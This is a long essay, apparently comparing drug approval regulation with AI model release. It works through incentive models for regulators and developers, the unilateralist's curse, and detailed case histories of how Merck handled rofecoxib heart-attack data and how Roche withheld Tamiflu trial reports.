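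The companies' press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14 percent. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter, so in 24 cases nobody could have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a company press release. Companies were more open when the agency wanted a new trial of safety or effectiveness, which they disclosed in 19 of 32 cases. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the related press releases mentioned this.

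In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who write about the FDA, objected that the study's numbers lacked context and that it didn't separate important reasons from trivial ones. They also suspected its FDA authors of campaigning for the right to publish the letters, and pointed out that 7 of the 33 refusals that appeared in both press releases and filings to the financial regulator were described more fully in the filings. The point about trivial reasons is a good argument against treating the 14 percent as a measure of concealment, since a press release can fairly omit a minor comment about packaging. But it doesn't explain why companies left out the deaths. Nearly half the letters cited problems with both safety and effectiveness, and only 13 percent cited neither.

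Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to begin a review. Chahal and colleagues found that companies announced 16 of the 103 refusals and gave 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its complete response letters in bulk. The first release contained more than 200, but Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the agency later approved and that most were already public. The September release was more revealing because its 89 letters, according to the FDA, concerned applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The agency also promised to publish future letters promptly.

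The FDA stopped publishing its rejection letters in April 2026, after a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned it to give sponsors more say and remove confidential information more fully. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reported that publication resumed on July 10 with letters going back to April 23. The agency has also proposed a rule that would widen its power to release them. The published letters omit trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and they contain the FDA's analysis but not the patient data behind it.

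### Powers after approval

Even a well-run trial cannot answer every question about a drug. For example, the FDA says it may still be uncertain how often a drug causes rare, serious harms when it decides whether to approve it. If 1,000 people take the heart failure pill in a trial, the chance that any of them will have a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000 is only about one in ten.

The FDA can attach conditions to an approval and change them later. It can require the company to study a suspected serious risk and order a new warning on the label when safety information emerges. Congress strengthened these powers in 2007, three years after the maker of the painkiller rofecoxib withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. For serious diseases, the agency can also grant "accelerated approval" based on an early sign that a drug is likely to help, normally with a further trial to confirm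 the benefit. In 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Vanrafia for a kidney disease because the drug reduced the protein in patients' urine.

The agency can also restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives a drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but allowed only registered doctors and pharmacies to supply the drug and required pregnancy tests for women who could conceive. These restrictions let some patients benefit from a drug that would be too dangerous to sell without them.

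The FDA's strongest power is withdrawing a drug's approval, but this can be slow when the company resists. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. A larger trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the FDA did not revoke the approval until April 2023.

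## How the decider's incentives change the decision

A company, a regulator and a research funder could read the same test results and still disagree about a release, because each stands to gain and lose different things. Simple algebra shows how much they can disagree.

### A threshold for release

Suppose that releasing a product brings society a benefit B but also, with probability p, causes a harm H. The expected harm is p × H, so the release is worthwhile if

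p < B/H

If a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and could cause $100 billion in harm, society should accept up to a 1 percent chance of that harm.

A developer that decides for itself compares its own gain with its own loss. If it captures a share b of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm, it profits from releasing when

p < (b/h) × (B/H)

Suppose the developer would keep 30 percent of the $1 billion benefit but is worth only $1 billion, so it would go bankrupt after paying for 1 percent of the $100 billion harm. It would then go ahead with the release if the chance of disaster were below 30 percent. At a 20 percent chance, it would expect to gain $300 million and lose $200 million, so it would go ahead even though society would expect a net loss of $19 billion.

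A developer that assesses its own release can also be too cautious. A richer company that gives its model away might capture only 2 percent of the benefit, because most of it goes to people who build things with the model, but bear 5 percent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. It would then release a model only if the chance of causing the harm were below 0.4 percent. It would hold back a model with a 0.7 percent chance, even though releasing it would benefit society by $300 million on average.

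A selfish company's choice depends only on the ratio of b, the share of the benefit it captures, to h, the share of the harm it bears. If both were 1 percent, it would make the same choice as a selfless company. Legal liability can raise h, but no court can collect more than the company and its insurers have, so liability is weakest against the largest harms.

A regulator doesn't share in the profit or pay damages, but it has a reputation to protect. Journalists can find people injured by a bad drug, but hardly anyone can identify the patients a missing drug would have saved. If a regulator therefore gives benefits a weight of 0.2 and harms a weight of 1, its threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Critics have long accused the FDA of this kind of bias.

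With these numbers, excessive caution costs society less than excessive risk-taking. A regulator that refuses a product with a 0.6 percent chance of harm costs society $400 million on average, while a developer that releases one with a 15 percent chance costs it $14 billion. But if almost all products are fairly safe, the regulator will have many more chances to make its mistake than the developer will, and 35 such refusals would cost as much as one such release. The advantage of caution also shrinks when the possible harm is closer in size to the benefit, as it may be with a drug for an often fatal disease.

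### How a veto changes the evidence

The calculation so far assumes p is known. In practice, someone has to estimate p from tests, and the power to refuse a product affects which tests companies run.

Suppose that an ineffective product passes the regulator's test with probability a, that approval is worth R to the company, and that the test costs c. A company that knows its product is useless can expect to earn a × R by testing it, so testing pays only if

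aR > c

Suppose an approval is worth $1 billion to a company and a trial costs $30 million. If useless products pass 5 percent of the time, testing one returns $50 million on average, for a profit of $20 million. If they pass 2.5 percent of the time, it returns $25 million on average, for a loss of $5 million. Halving the pass rate therefore more than halves the number of bad approvals, because companies stop submitting products they know to be useless.

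Without a veto, the company can collect R whether or not the product passes, so the test deters nobody.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, used this inequality to explain why regulators demand such strong evidence. Once a trial is finished, a regulator choosing between an old treatment and a new one might sensibly pick whichever did better, even by a small margin. To justify the usual 5 percent threshold by caution alone, the regulator would have to weigh adopting a worse treatment about 102 times as heavily as missing an equally large improvement. Tetenov argued that the threshold makes more sense as a deterrent. Applicants know more than the regulator, and the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, so the test has to be strict enough to make them unprofitable. To do that, it must pass useless products at a rate no higher than c/R. Tetenov (2016),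 in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, put that limit at around 15 percent for an average phase 3 trial, which would make the FDA's usual standard much stricter than deterrence requires.

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) considered cheap trials and very profitable drugs, and found that a company could expect to profit from testing a placebo if the approval rule was loose enough. They assumed that phase 3 trials would cost the company $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, testing a placebo loses money on average unless approval is worth more than about $80 billion. That threshold falls to $10 billion if approval requires one trial with an especially strong result, and to about $1 billion if it requires one success in two trials. The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the drug aducanumab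 after one trial succeeded and another failed.

By the same arithmetic, if one $50 million trial were enough for approval, a company could expect to profit from testing a useless drug that would earn more than $2 billion once approved, because a useless drug passes a trial at the ordinary threshold 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA's new one-trial default therefore depends heavily on the confirmatory evidence the agency wants alongside the trial.

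Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know that a drug is useless, which greatly weakens the deterrent. In the example of the $30 million trial and the $1 billion approval, if a drug that works passes 80 percent of the time, a company that thinks its drug has even a 1 percent chance of working can expect to profit from the trial. If the drug had to pass two such trials, and the company paid for the second only after the drug passed the first, it would need about a 5 percent chance of working. The inequality therefore deters companies from testing only nearly hopeless drugs, and the trials have to catch the other ineffective ones. Companies have other reasons not to gamble, including lawsuits, damage to their reputation and insurers who may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence.

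A strict standard can also keep good products off the market. For example, a company might have an effective drug for a rare disease that would earn only $35 million if approved. With a 90 percent chance of approval, the expected earnings are $31.5 million, just enough to justify a trial that costs $30 million. If a stricter rule cuts that chance to 80 percent, the expected earnings fall to $28 million and the company drops the drug. The regulator may never learn that the drug existed, because it was never asked to approve it.

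Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, proved that there is a critical threshold below which extra strictness doesn't help, because the makers of inferior products already don't apply and a tighter rule only keeps out good ones. For cancer drugs with revenue of about $5 billion, they estimated this threshold at between 10 and 20 percent, compared with the usual 5 percent. The estimates are a poor guide to what the FDA should do, because they are based on rough public cost figures and the assumption that companies know how well their drugs work. But they do show why a single threshold for every drug suits some markets better than others.

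The same reasoning applies to a dangerous AI model that might pass a safety test by luck, except that the test may be much cheaper. If an evaluation costs $1 million and release is worth $1 billion, the test deters developers only if dangerous models pass less than 0.1 percent of the time. A developer could also repeat a cheap test until the model passed. If each attempt had an independent 2.5 percent chance of a false pass, ten attempts would produce at least one 22 percent of the time. A regulator can allow for this only if it knows about all ten attempts. Carpenter and Ezell point out that formal models of approval regulation assume that the regulator can see each test and knows what it cost.

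Regulators can also release a product in stages as evidence comes in, which lets companies stop testing at a lucky moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, worked out how to keep companies from profiting from this. Their method gives the evidence a score that starts at 1 and, for a useless product, does not rise on average. The chance that such a product ever reaches a score of 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long testing continues.

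The regulator can then treat the company's entry cost as a budget. Suppose that cost is $30 million. Limited access worth $200 million at a score of 20 uses $10 million of the budget (200/20), and wider access worth another $1 billion at a score of 50 uses the remaining $20 million (1,000/50). A company with a useless product then cannot profit on average, no matter when it stops. The calculation accounts for the regulator being unable to take back access it has granted, so it is relevant to published weights.

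### Who runs the tests and who approves the product

Companies also decide how much to test. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analysed a company that pays for research, publishes the results as they arrive and can stop at any time. The company wants approval whether or not its product is good. They compared three ways of dividing control and matched them to stages in the history of American drug law.

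| | Who controls approval | When the company stops testing | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company control (before 1938) | Patients or doctors, who can only accept or decline what the company offers | As soon as they would just accept; it persists longest after bad results | Most | Fewest |
| Regulator can keep asking for more (1938 Act) | The regulator | When the regulator is satisfied; it gives up soonest after bad results | Fewest | Most |
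| Regulator commits to a standard in advance (after 1962) | The regulator | When it meets the standard; it gives up later than under the 1938 Act | In between | In between |

Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 new drugs are good, that a good drug helps patients as much as a bad one harms them, and that nobody knows at first which are which. Patients will accept a drug once it is 50 percent likely to be good, so a company that controls the release decision stops testing at that point. Suppose it also abandons a drug if that likelihood falls to 5 percent. About 44 drugs will then reach the market, 22 good and 22 bad, and the company will abandon 3 good ones. Patients gain nothing overall, despite the research, because the company stops testing when a drug is still as likely to harm them as to help them.

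Now suppose a regulator insists on 95 percent certainty. Approval is harder to get, so the company gives up sooner, say when a drug's chances fall to 10 percent. About 18 drugs reach the market, and 17 of them are good. Patients are much better off, although the company now abandons 8 good drugs.

A regulator that doesn't pay for the research will always be tempted to ask for a little more, much as Frances Kelsey kept asking Merrell for more data on thalidomide. Companies that expect this will give up on promising drugs. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard of evidence, because the company then has a reason to persist. This is a good argument for the FDA and companies meeting to discuss a trial's design before it starts.

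More surprisingly, they find that company control can be best for society when research is expensive or delay causes large losses. This is partly because companies abandon fewer good products, and partly because social benefit here includes the company's profit. If each approval in the example is worth as much to the company as a good drug is to patients, company control produces 44 units before research costs, all of them profit. The strict regulator produces 34, but patients get 16 of those, so someone who cares mainly about patients would prefer the regulator.

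The result is also a weak argument for letting AI developers judge their own releases, because in this version of company control, patients and doctors can still decline the drug, but many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm would never have chosen to use it.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that initially knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two public tests before it applies for approval or withdraws. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can reject the application. Companies with the best products and early results tend to apply first, while those with weaker products test again or give up. The regulator can deter companies with the worst products from applying, but it has trouble identifying products just below its standard, so it approves some of them.

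Their analysis predicts that a regulator will approve more bad products from the applicants it has most reason to trust. A large company can easily afford another test, so applying early suggests that it is confident in its product. A small company that has paid for a long series of tests also appears confident. The regulator approves more applications in both cases, so it accepts more bad products but refuses fewer good ones.

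Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions about bad approvals against FDA decisions, using serious label changes after approval and withdrawal in another developed country as signs of a mistake. Among larger companies' drugs that had spent a long time in development, those from the most experienced companies had fewer of both problems, as predicted. The evidence for the reverse pattern after short development is thin, because the pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs. Carpenter and Ting didn't try to count wrongful refusals, because nobody can know how a drug would have performed if no country ever approved it.

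### When several developers can each release

A regulator can stop every company from selling a drug. But if ten laboratories can each build a similar AI model, one can publish it even if the other nine decide it is too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every laboratory cares only about the common good, because the laboratory most likely to publish is the one that most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

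Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 40 percent. To bring that 40 percent down to 5 percent, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5 percent.

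The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers read the same research, hire from one another and use many of the same tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be only 5 percent. For a case in between, suppose that a flaw in a shared test misleads all ten developers 4 percent of the time, and that otherwise each has about a 1 percent chance of making its own mistake. Each is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one releases the model is about 14 percent. The 40 percent figure is therefore probably too high for developers that really have a 5 percent error rate.

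Differences between developers have the opposite effect. If nine careful laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of error and one reckless laboratory has a 41 percent chance, the average is still 5 percent, but the chance of a release rises to 46 percent if the errors are independent. The developer with the weakest standards largely determines the result, and its standards may be weak because it gets much of the benefit and bears little of the harm.

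Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party would be reluctant to act alone. Requiring a majority would be one way to apply it. With independent errors, the chance that at least six of the ten wrongly approve the model is about 3 in a million. With the flawed shared test, the chance is still 4 percent, because voting can't correct a mistake that everybody makes. A single regulator that relied on the same test would have the same problem. Having a regulator in each country wouldn't remove the curse either, because the most permissive one would in effect decide for all of them.

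Requiring agreement can also block safe releases. If all ten developers had to approve a release, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block about 40 percent of safe models. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes that the principle's proponents concede that history doesn't clearly support it.

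## Rofecoxib: how a sponsor controlled evidence of heart attacks

Common painkillers for arthritis, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, cited an estimate that these effects killed 16,500 Americans a year. The painkillers block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and clot blood. The drug company Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2 and so relieve pain with less damage to the stomach.

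A drug that blocked COX-2 but not COX-1 might make heart attacks more likely, because COX-2 is also the body's main source of a substance that prevents clots. Merck's staff discussed this risk before rofecoxib went on sale. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), a sharply critical history, quotes emails from February 1997. One Merck executive feared that trial patients who were not allowed aspirin would have more clots, which would "kill the drug". A colleague suggested excluding people with heart disease so that a difference between the groups might not show.

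The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual pain. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, later told the Senate that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in the trials the FDA reviewed, and that these trials had not shown an increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

### The VIGOR trial

Before approval, Merck had shown that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers visible through an endoscope. It began the VIGOR trial in January 1999 to test whether patients would also have fewer dangerous bleeds. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and the rest took naproxen. The median follow-up was nine months.

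Each group had about 4,000 patients. Ulcers, bleeds and similar stomach problems affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. The most serious of these affected 16 patients on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The rofecoxib group therefore had 21 fewer patients with serious stomach problems and 16 more with heart attacks.

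VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients without pain relief would have suffered and dropped out. Without one, the trial alone could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Bombardier and colleagues favored the second explanation. They reported the stomach results as rofecoxib's risk relative to naproxen's, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, giving naproxen a relative risk of 0.2. If they had reported heart attacks the same way as the stomach results, readers would have seen a four- or fivefold increase on rofecoxib.

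Naproxen does reduce clotting, so the explanation was plausible, but the drug would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80 percent, to account for the whole gap. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevented about 30 percent in trials that Berman cites. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written in March 2000 that the heart problems were "clearly there". In January 2001 he told the company's chief executive that nobody could prove naproxen explained all of the difference.

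### Three missing heart attacks

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR results in November 2000. The article gave percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks, and it left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. According to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck had stopped counting heart problems in February 2000 but went on counting stomach problems for about another month. The three omitted heart attacks happened after the February cutoff. The analysis could therefore show further benefits to the stomach in those last weeks, but no further harm to the heart.

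The journal's editors learned of the three cases in 2001 from data the FDA had made public, but assumed that the authors had heard of them too late to include them. A memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the authors had known of the cases by July 2000, as *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its submission, and they asked for a correction.

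The authors refused. Claire Bombardier told CMAJ that Merck had chosen the earlier date in advance, to leave time for experts to check the heart cases. She said the academic authors were satisfied that Merck had chosen it before the three heart attacks occurred. Another author, Thomas Schnitzer, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the deleted table had been empty, and that a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. Merck pointed out that it had given the data to the FDA in 2000, MM+M reported.

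Setting a cut-off in advance is good practice, and a reason to keep the three cases out of the main analysis, but the paper could still have mentioned them. Schnitzer is right that including them barely changes the best estimate, but it changes the range of plausible values more. If rofecoxib were harmless and naproxen protected the heart as well as aspirin does, patients on rofecoxib would have had about 1.4 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. That figure is just inside the 95 percent confidence interval based on 17 heart attacks (1.39 to 17.37) and outside the one based on 20 (1.68 to 20.13).

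The journal had its own conflict of interest. It sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000.

### What the FDA knew and what it could order

The FDA had the full count of heart attacks long before most doctors did. Merck finished VIGOR in March 2000 and sent the agency the results in June, according to the *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (Grassley, 2004). An FDA advisory committee publicly discussed the heart attacks in February 2001 and recommended describing them on the label, but the new label did not appear until April 2002.

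KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that Kweder blamed the 14 months of negotiation on the FDA's lack of authority. The agency could refuse to approve a drug until the company accepted its label wording, but after approval it had to bargain, and each side rejected many of the other's proposals. It could threaten little besides taking the drug off the market. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official, thought the agency also made poor use of the authority it had.

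The new label included the VIGOR heart findings and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose, but the findings were not in the "Warnings" section. According to David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

Nobody had yet run a trial designed to measure rofecoxib's risk to the heart. Merck considered one in 2000 but saw no "compelling marketing need" and feared it would suggest a lack of confidence in the drug, according to documents Berman quotes. In August 2001 three cardiologists, one of whom had advised the FDA at the February meeting, called such a trial mandatory. The FDA could encourage Merck to run one but had no general power to require it.

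### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

The answer came from Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon. The trial gave 2,586 people who had already had such growths either 25 milligrams a day or a placebo for up to three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on the placebo. In all, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the comparison group took a placebo, and the rofecoxib dose was one that doctors recommended for long-term use.

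The safety board advised stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on September 30, 2004. The drug had been on sale for more than five years and was earning over $2.5 billion a year.

The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the risk came to light "only by happenstance" (Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*). His account is closer to the truth than Kweder's, which credited the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The agency did insist that Merck monitor heart problems in its later studies and send in the data, but APPROVe was designed to study the colon and began enrolling patients in February 2000, before VIGOR had finished.

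Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on the placebo had clotting problems; afterwards, 24 and 6 did. The journal corrected the article in 2006 because it had misdescribed a statistical test. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show that shorter use was safe.

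### What the lawsuits revealed

More than 10,000 lawsuits followed, making Merck's internal documents public. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) examined documents about trials of the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two of these trials found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo.

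That analysis included every patient, whether or not they kept taking the pills. The analysis Merck sent the FDA that July counted only deaths during treatment or soon after it, which made the difference look smaller. This method would leave out the death of a patient who felt ill, stopped taking the drug and died two months later. According to HealthDay, the published articles described rofecoxib as "well tolerated" but included no statistical analysis of the deaths. The 2002 label cited Alzheimer's data as showing no increase in heart risk. That claim could be accurate, since the deaths had many causes, but a doctor would still have wanted to know about them.

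American Medical News (2008) reported that Merck called the charges "false, misleading" or lacking in context and said it had provided complete mortality data. Its lawyer said the company had later sent the FDA revised figures. This doesn't fully answer Psaty and Kronmal's complaint that the agency and the public had not received the analysis promptly.

Merck also had enough data to find the heart risk earlier. *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* (Joseph Ross and colleagues, 2009) combined the company's trials in the order their results became available. By June 2001, patients on rofecoxib had a 35 percent higher rate of clotting problems or death than those on placebo, a difference of borderline statistical significance. By April 2002, the month of the new label, the increase was 39 percent and the result was clearer. Merck's own pooled analysis, published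 in 2001, had found no significant increase over placebo, but it covered different trials and counted different outcomes.

The first two authors listed on Merck's analysis were university researchers, Marvin Konstam and Matthew Weir. Emails show that a Merck employee sent them a finished manuscript for comment, and Berman found that the published version was virtually identical. Konstam says he did enough to count as an author. In an earlier study of the court documents, Ross and colleagues found that Merck had often recruited academics as first authors of articles its employees had written. Merck's lawyer replied that the academics "were involved with the drafting and review", according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. Even if they were, readers could not tell how much of an apparently independent article was the company's work.

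### Graham's testimony

Seven weeks after the withdrawal, Graham told a Senate committee that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He said that 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

Graham reached this range by applying the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe to Americans' use of the drug. His own study of Kaiser Permanente patients in California gave an estimate of nearly 28,000 cases, which he considered far too low. The higher range is shaky because VIGOR's fivefold risk is based on only 24 heart attacks and is too high if naproxen gave any protection. But even the lower figure would make rofecoxib one of the most harmful drugs the FDA has approved.

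Graham and his superiors also disagreed about how they had treated his study. He had concluded that nobody should take the high dose, and testified that managers pressed him to change that conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the work at a conference. Kweder said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Graham's best evidence was an email in which the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested a change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. If Graham described the email accurately, the objection was about policy as well as science.

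He blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and acting meant admitting a possible mistake. The safety office could only try to persuade the approving office. He also objected that the FDA treated an approved drug as safe until someone proved it dangerous to the usual statistical standard. Missing evidence, which counts against a company before approval, therefore helped Merck afterward, even though Merck was best able to supply it.

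### The 2007 law

The FDA approved rofecoxib before anyone had done the trial that could determine its risk to the heart. Merck then chose which trials to run and how to count the results, and the agency had no power to overrule it. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 dealt mainly with this lack of power. It gave the FDA its current authority to order safety studies and label changes, restrict how a drug is supplied, and fine companies that don't comply. When the FDA wants a label change, the company has 30 days to propose wording or object, and discussions normally last no more than another 30 days before the agency can impose the change.

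With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a heart trial soon after seeing the VIGOR results and changed the label within months. The Act also made companies register most trials and post their findings, but it left them in charge of the trials. In July 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the main trial behind the approval of avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels. MedPage Today's *NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved Avacopan* (2026) reports that someone reassessed nine patients' results after the trial data were unblinded, without the knowledge of the paper's two academic authors. An FDA investigation uncovered this only after the agency had approved the drug.

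## Oseltamivir: what unpublished trial reports changed

The main article on rofecoxib left out three heart attacks, but anyone checking the main claim for the flu drug oseltamivir lacked eight of the ten trials behind it. The Swiss company Roche sells oseltamivir as Tamiflu. The FDA approved it in 1999 and European regulators in 2002. Experts broadly agree that it shortens a bout of flu if patients take it early, but governments bought it in bulk because they expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia, and so reduce hospital admissions and deaths in a pandemic.

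Britain spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). It spent another £136 million on zanamivir (Relenza), a similar drug that patients inhale. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of oseltamivir before swine flu appeared in 2009, as Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar noted in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (2012).

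### Ten trials, two of them published

Before the British government enlarged its stockpile, the Cabinet Office found no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths from flu, and very limited evidence that they reduced complications and hospital admissions. A scientific advisory committee nevertheless recommended assuming a 40 to 50 percent cut in both admissions and deaths, which it inferred from the limited published evidence and some unpublished data. On that assumption, the business case showed a net benefit of about £32 billion a year in the worst-case scenario.

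Doshi and colleagues traced most, and perhaps all, of the official claims in the United States, Australia and Europe to one paper. *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser, Wat and colleagues, 2003) pooled ten of Roche's placebo-controlled trials, with 3,564 patients. Among those with confirmed flu, 4.6 percent of patients on oseltamivir and 10.3 percent on placebo developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics. Hospitals admitted 9 of 1,350 patients on the drug and 18 of 1,063 on placebo, a rate about 60 percent lower with the drug.

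The claim about admissions therefore depended on 27 people. Roche had funded the analysis, and journals had published only two of the ten trials.

### Four years of asking

In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers had concluded that oseltamivir prevented chest complications. According to Cohen's *Complications* (2009), Hayashi pointed out that they had taken this conclusion from Kaiser's paper without analysing the data. The reviewers then asked Kaiser and the researchers who had published the two trials for the original data, according to their own account in *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (2011).

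Roche turned the reviewers down in October because it had already given its study reports to another group for a similar analysis. It then offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from disclosing the data or the agreement's existence. They declined to sign, and in December they published an article in the medical journal *BMJ* questioning the claim about complications. Smith (2009), replying for the company in *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, said the reviewers might have left out important evidence, namely Kaiser's analysis. Roche also promised to release full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days".

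A clinical study report is a company's full account of a trial, prepared for regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the trial's protocol, the plan for analysing the results and many detailed tables. Roche sent about 3,200 pages, containing only parts of the reports on the ten trials. It sent no reports on the other Tamiflu trials the reviewers had since identified.

Over the next year and a half, Roche gave a series of reasons for not sending more. In August 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they had copied journalists into their emails. In January 2011 it told them they already had all the data they needed. In April it said that judging benefits and risks in such detail was the job of regulators. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, also lacked full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials,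 apparently because it had never asked for them.

Some of Roche's concerns were reasonable. It had to protect patients' privacy, though it could have done so by blacking out personal details. It also asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for unflattering results. The reviewers published their plan in December 2010 but still received no more reports.

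The reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the EMA in 2011 through a freedom of information request. The *BMJ* kept pressing Roche. In *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (2012), the journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, reminded a member of the company's board that the British government had commissioned the review. Roche gave way in April 2013 and offered the reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored, edited to protect patients and "legitimate commercial interests" (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*).

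### What the reports showed

A year later, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) published the new Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They formally analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, symptoms first eased 16.8 hours sooner with the drug, after 6.3 days instead of 7. In otherwise healthy children, they eased 29 hours sooner, but the reviewers found no effect in children with asthma.

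They also found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The data were compatible with anything from about eight or nine fewer admissions per 1,000 adults treated to eight or nine more. Investigators recorded one fewer case of pneumonia per 100 patients on oseltamivir, but the trials had no definition of pneumonia, and none of the treatment trials reported cases confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not significant. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether oseltamivir prevents complications.

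The evidence on common side effects was clearer. Treatment caused vomiting in one in 22 adults and nausea in one in 28. Among people taking the drug to prevent flu, one in 33 avoided a case with symptoms, and about one in 94 had a psychiatric problem they would not otherwise have had, though the true figure could be as low as one in 1,500.

The reports also contained details that journal readers could not have known. In 11 oseltamivir studies, the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so patients or doctors might have guessed who was taking which. Doshi and colleagues had already found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers reported none.

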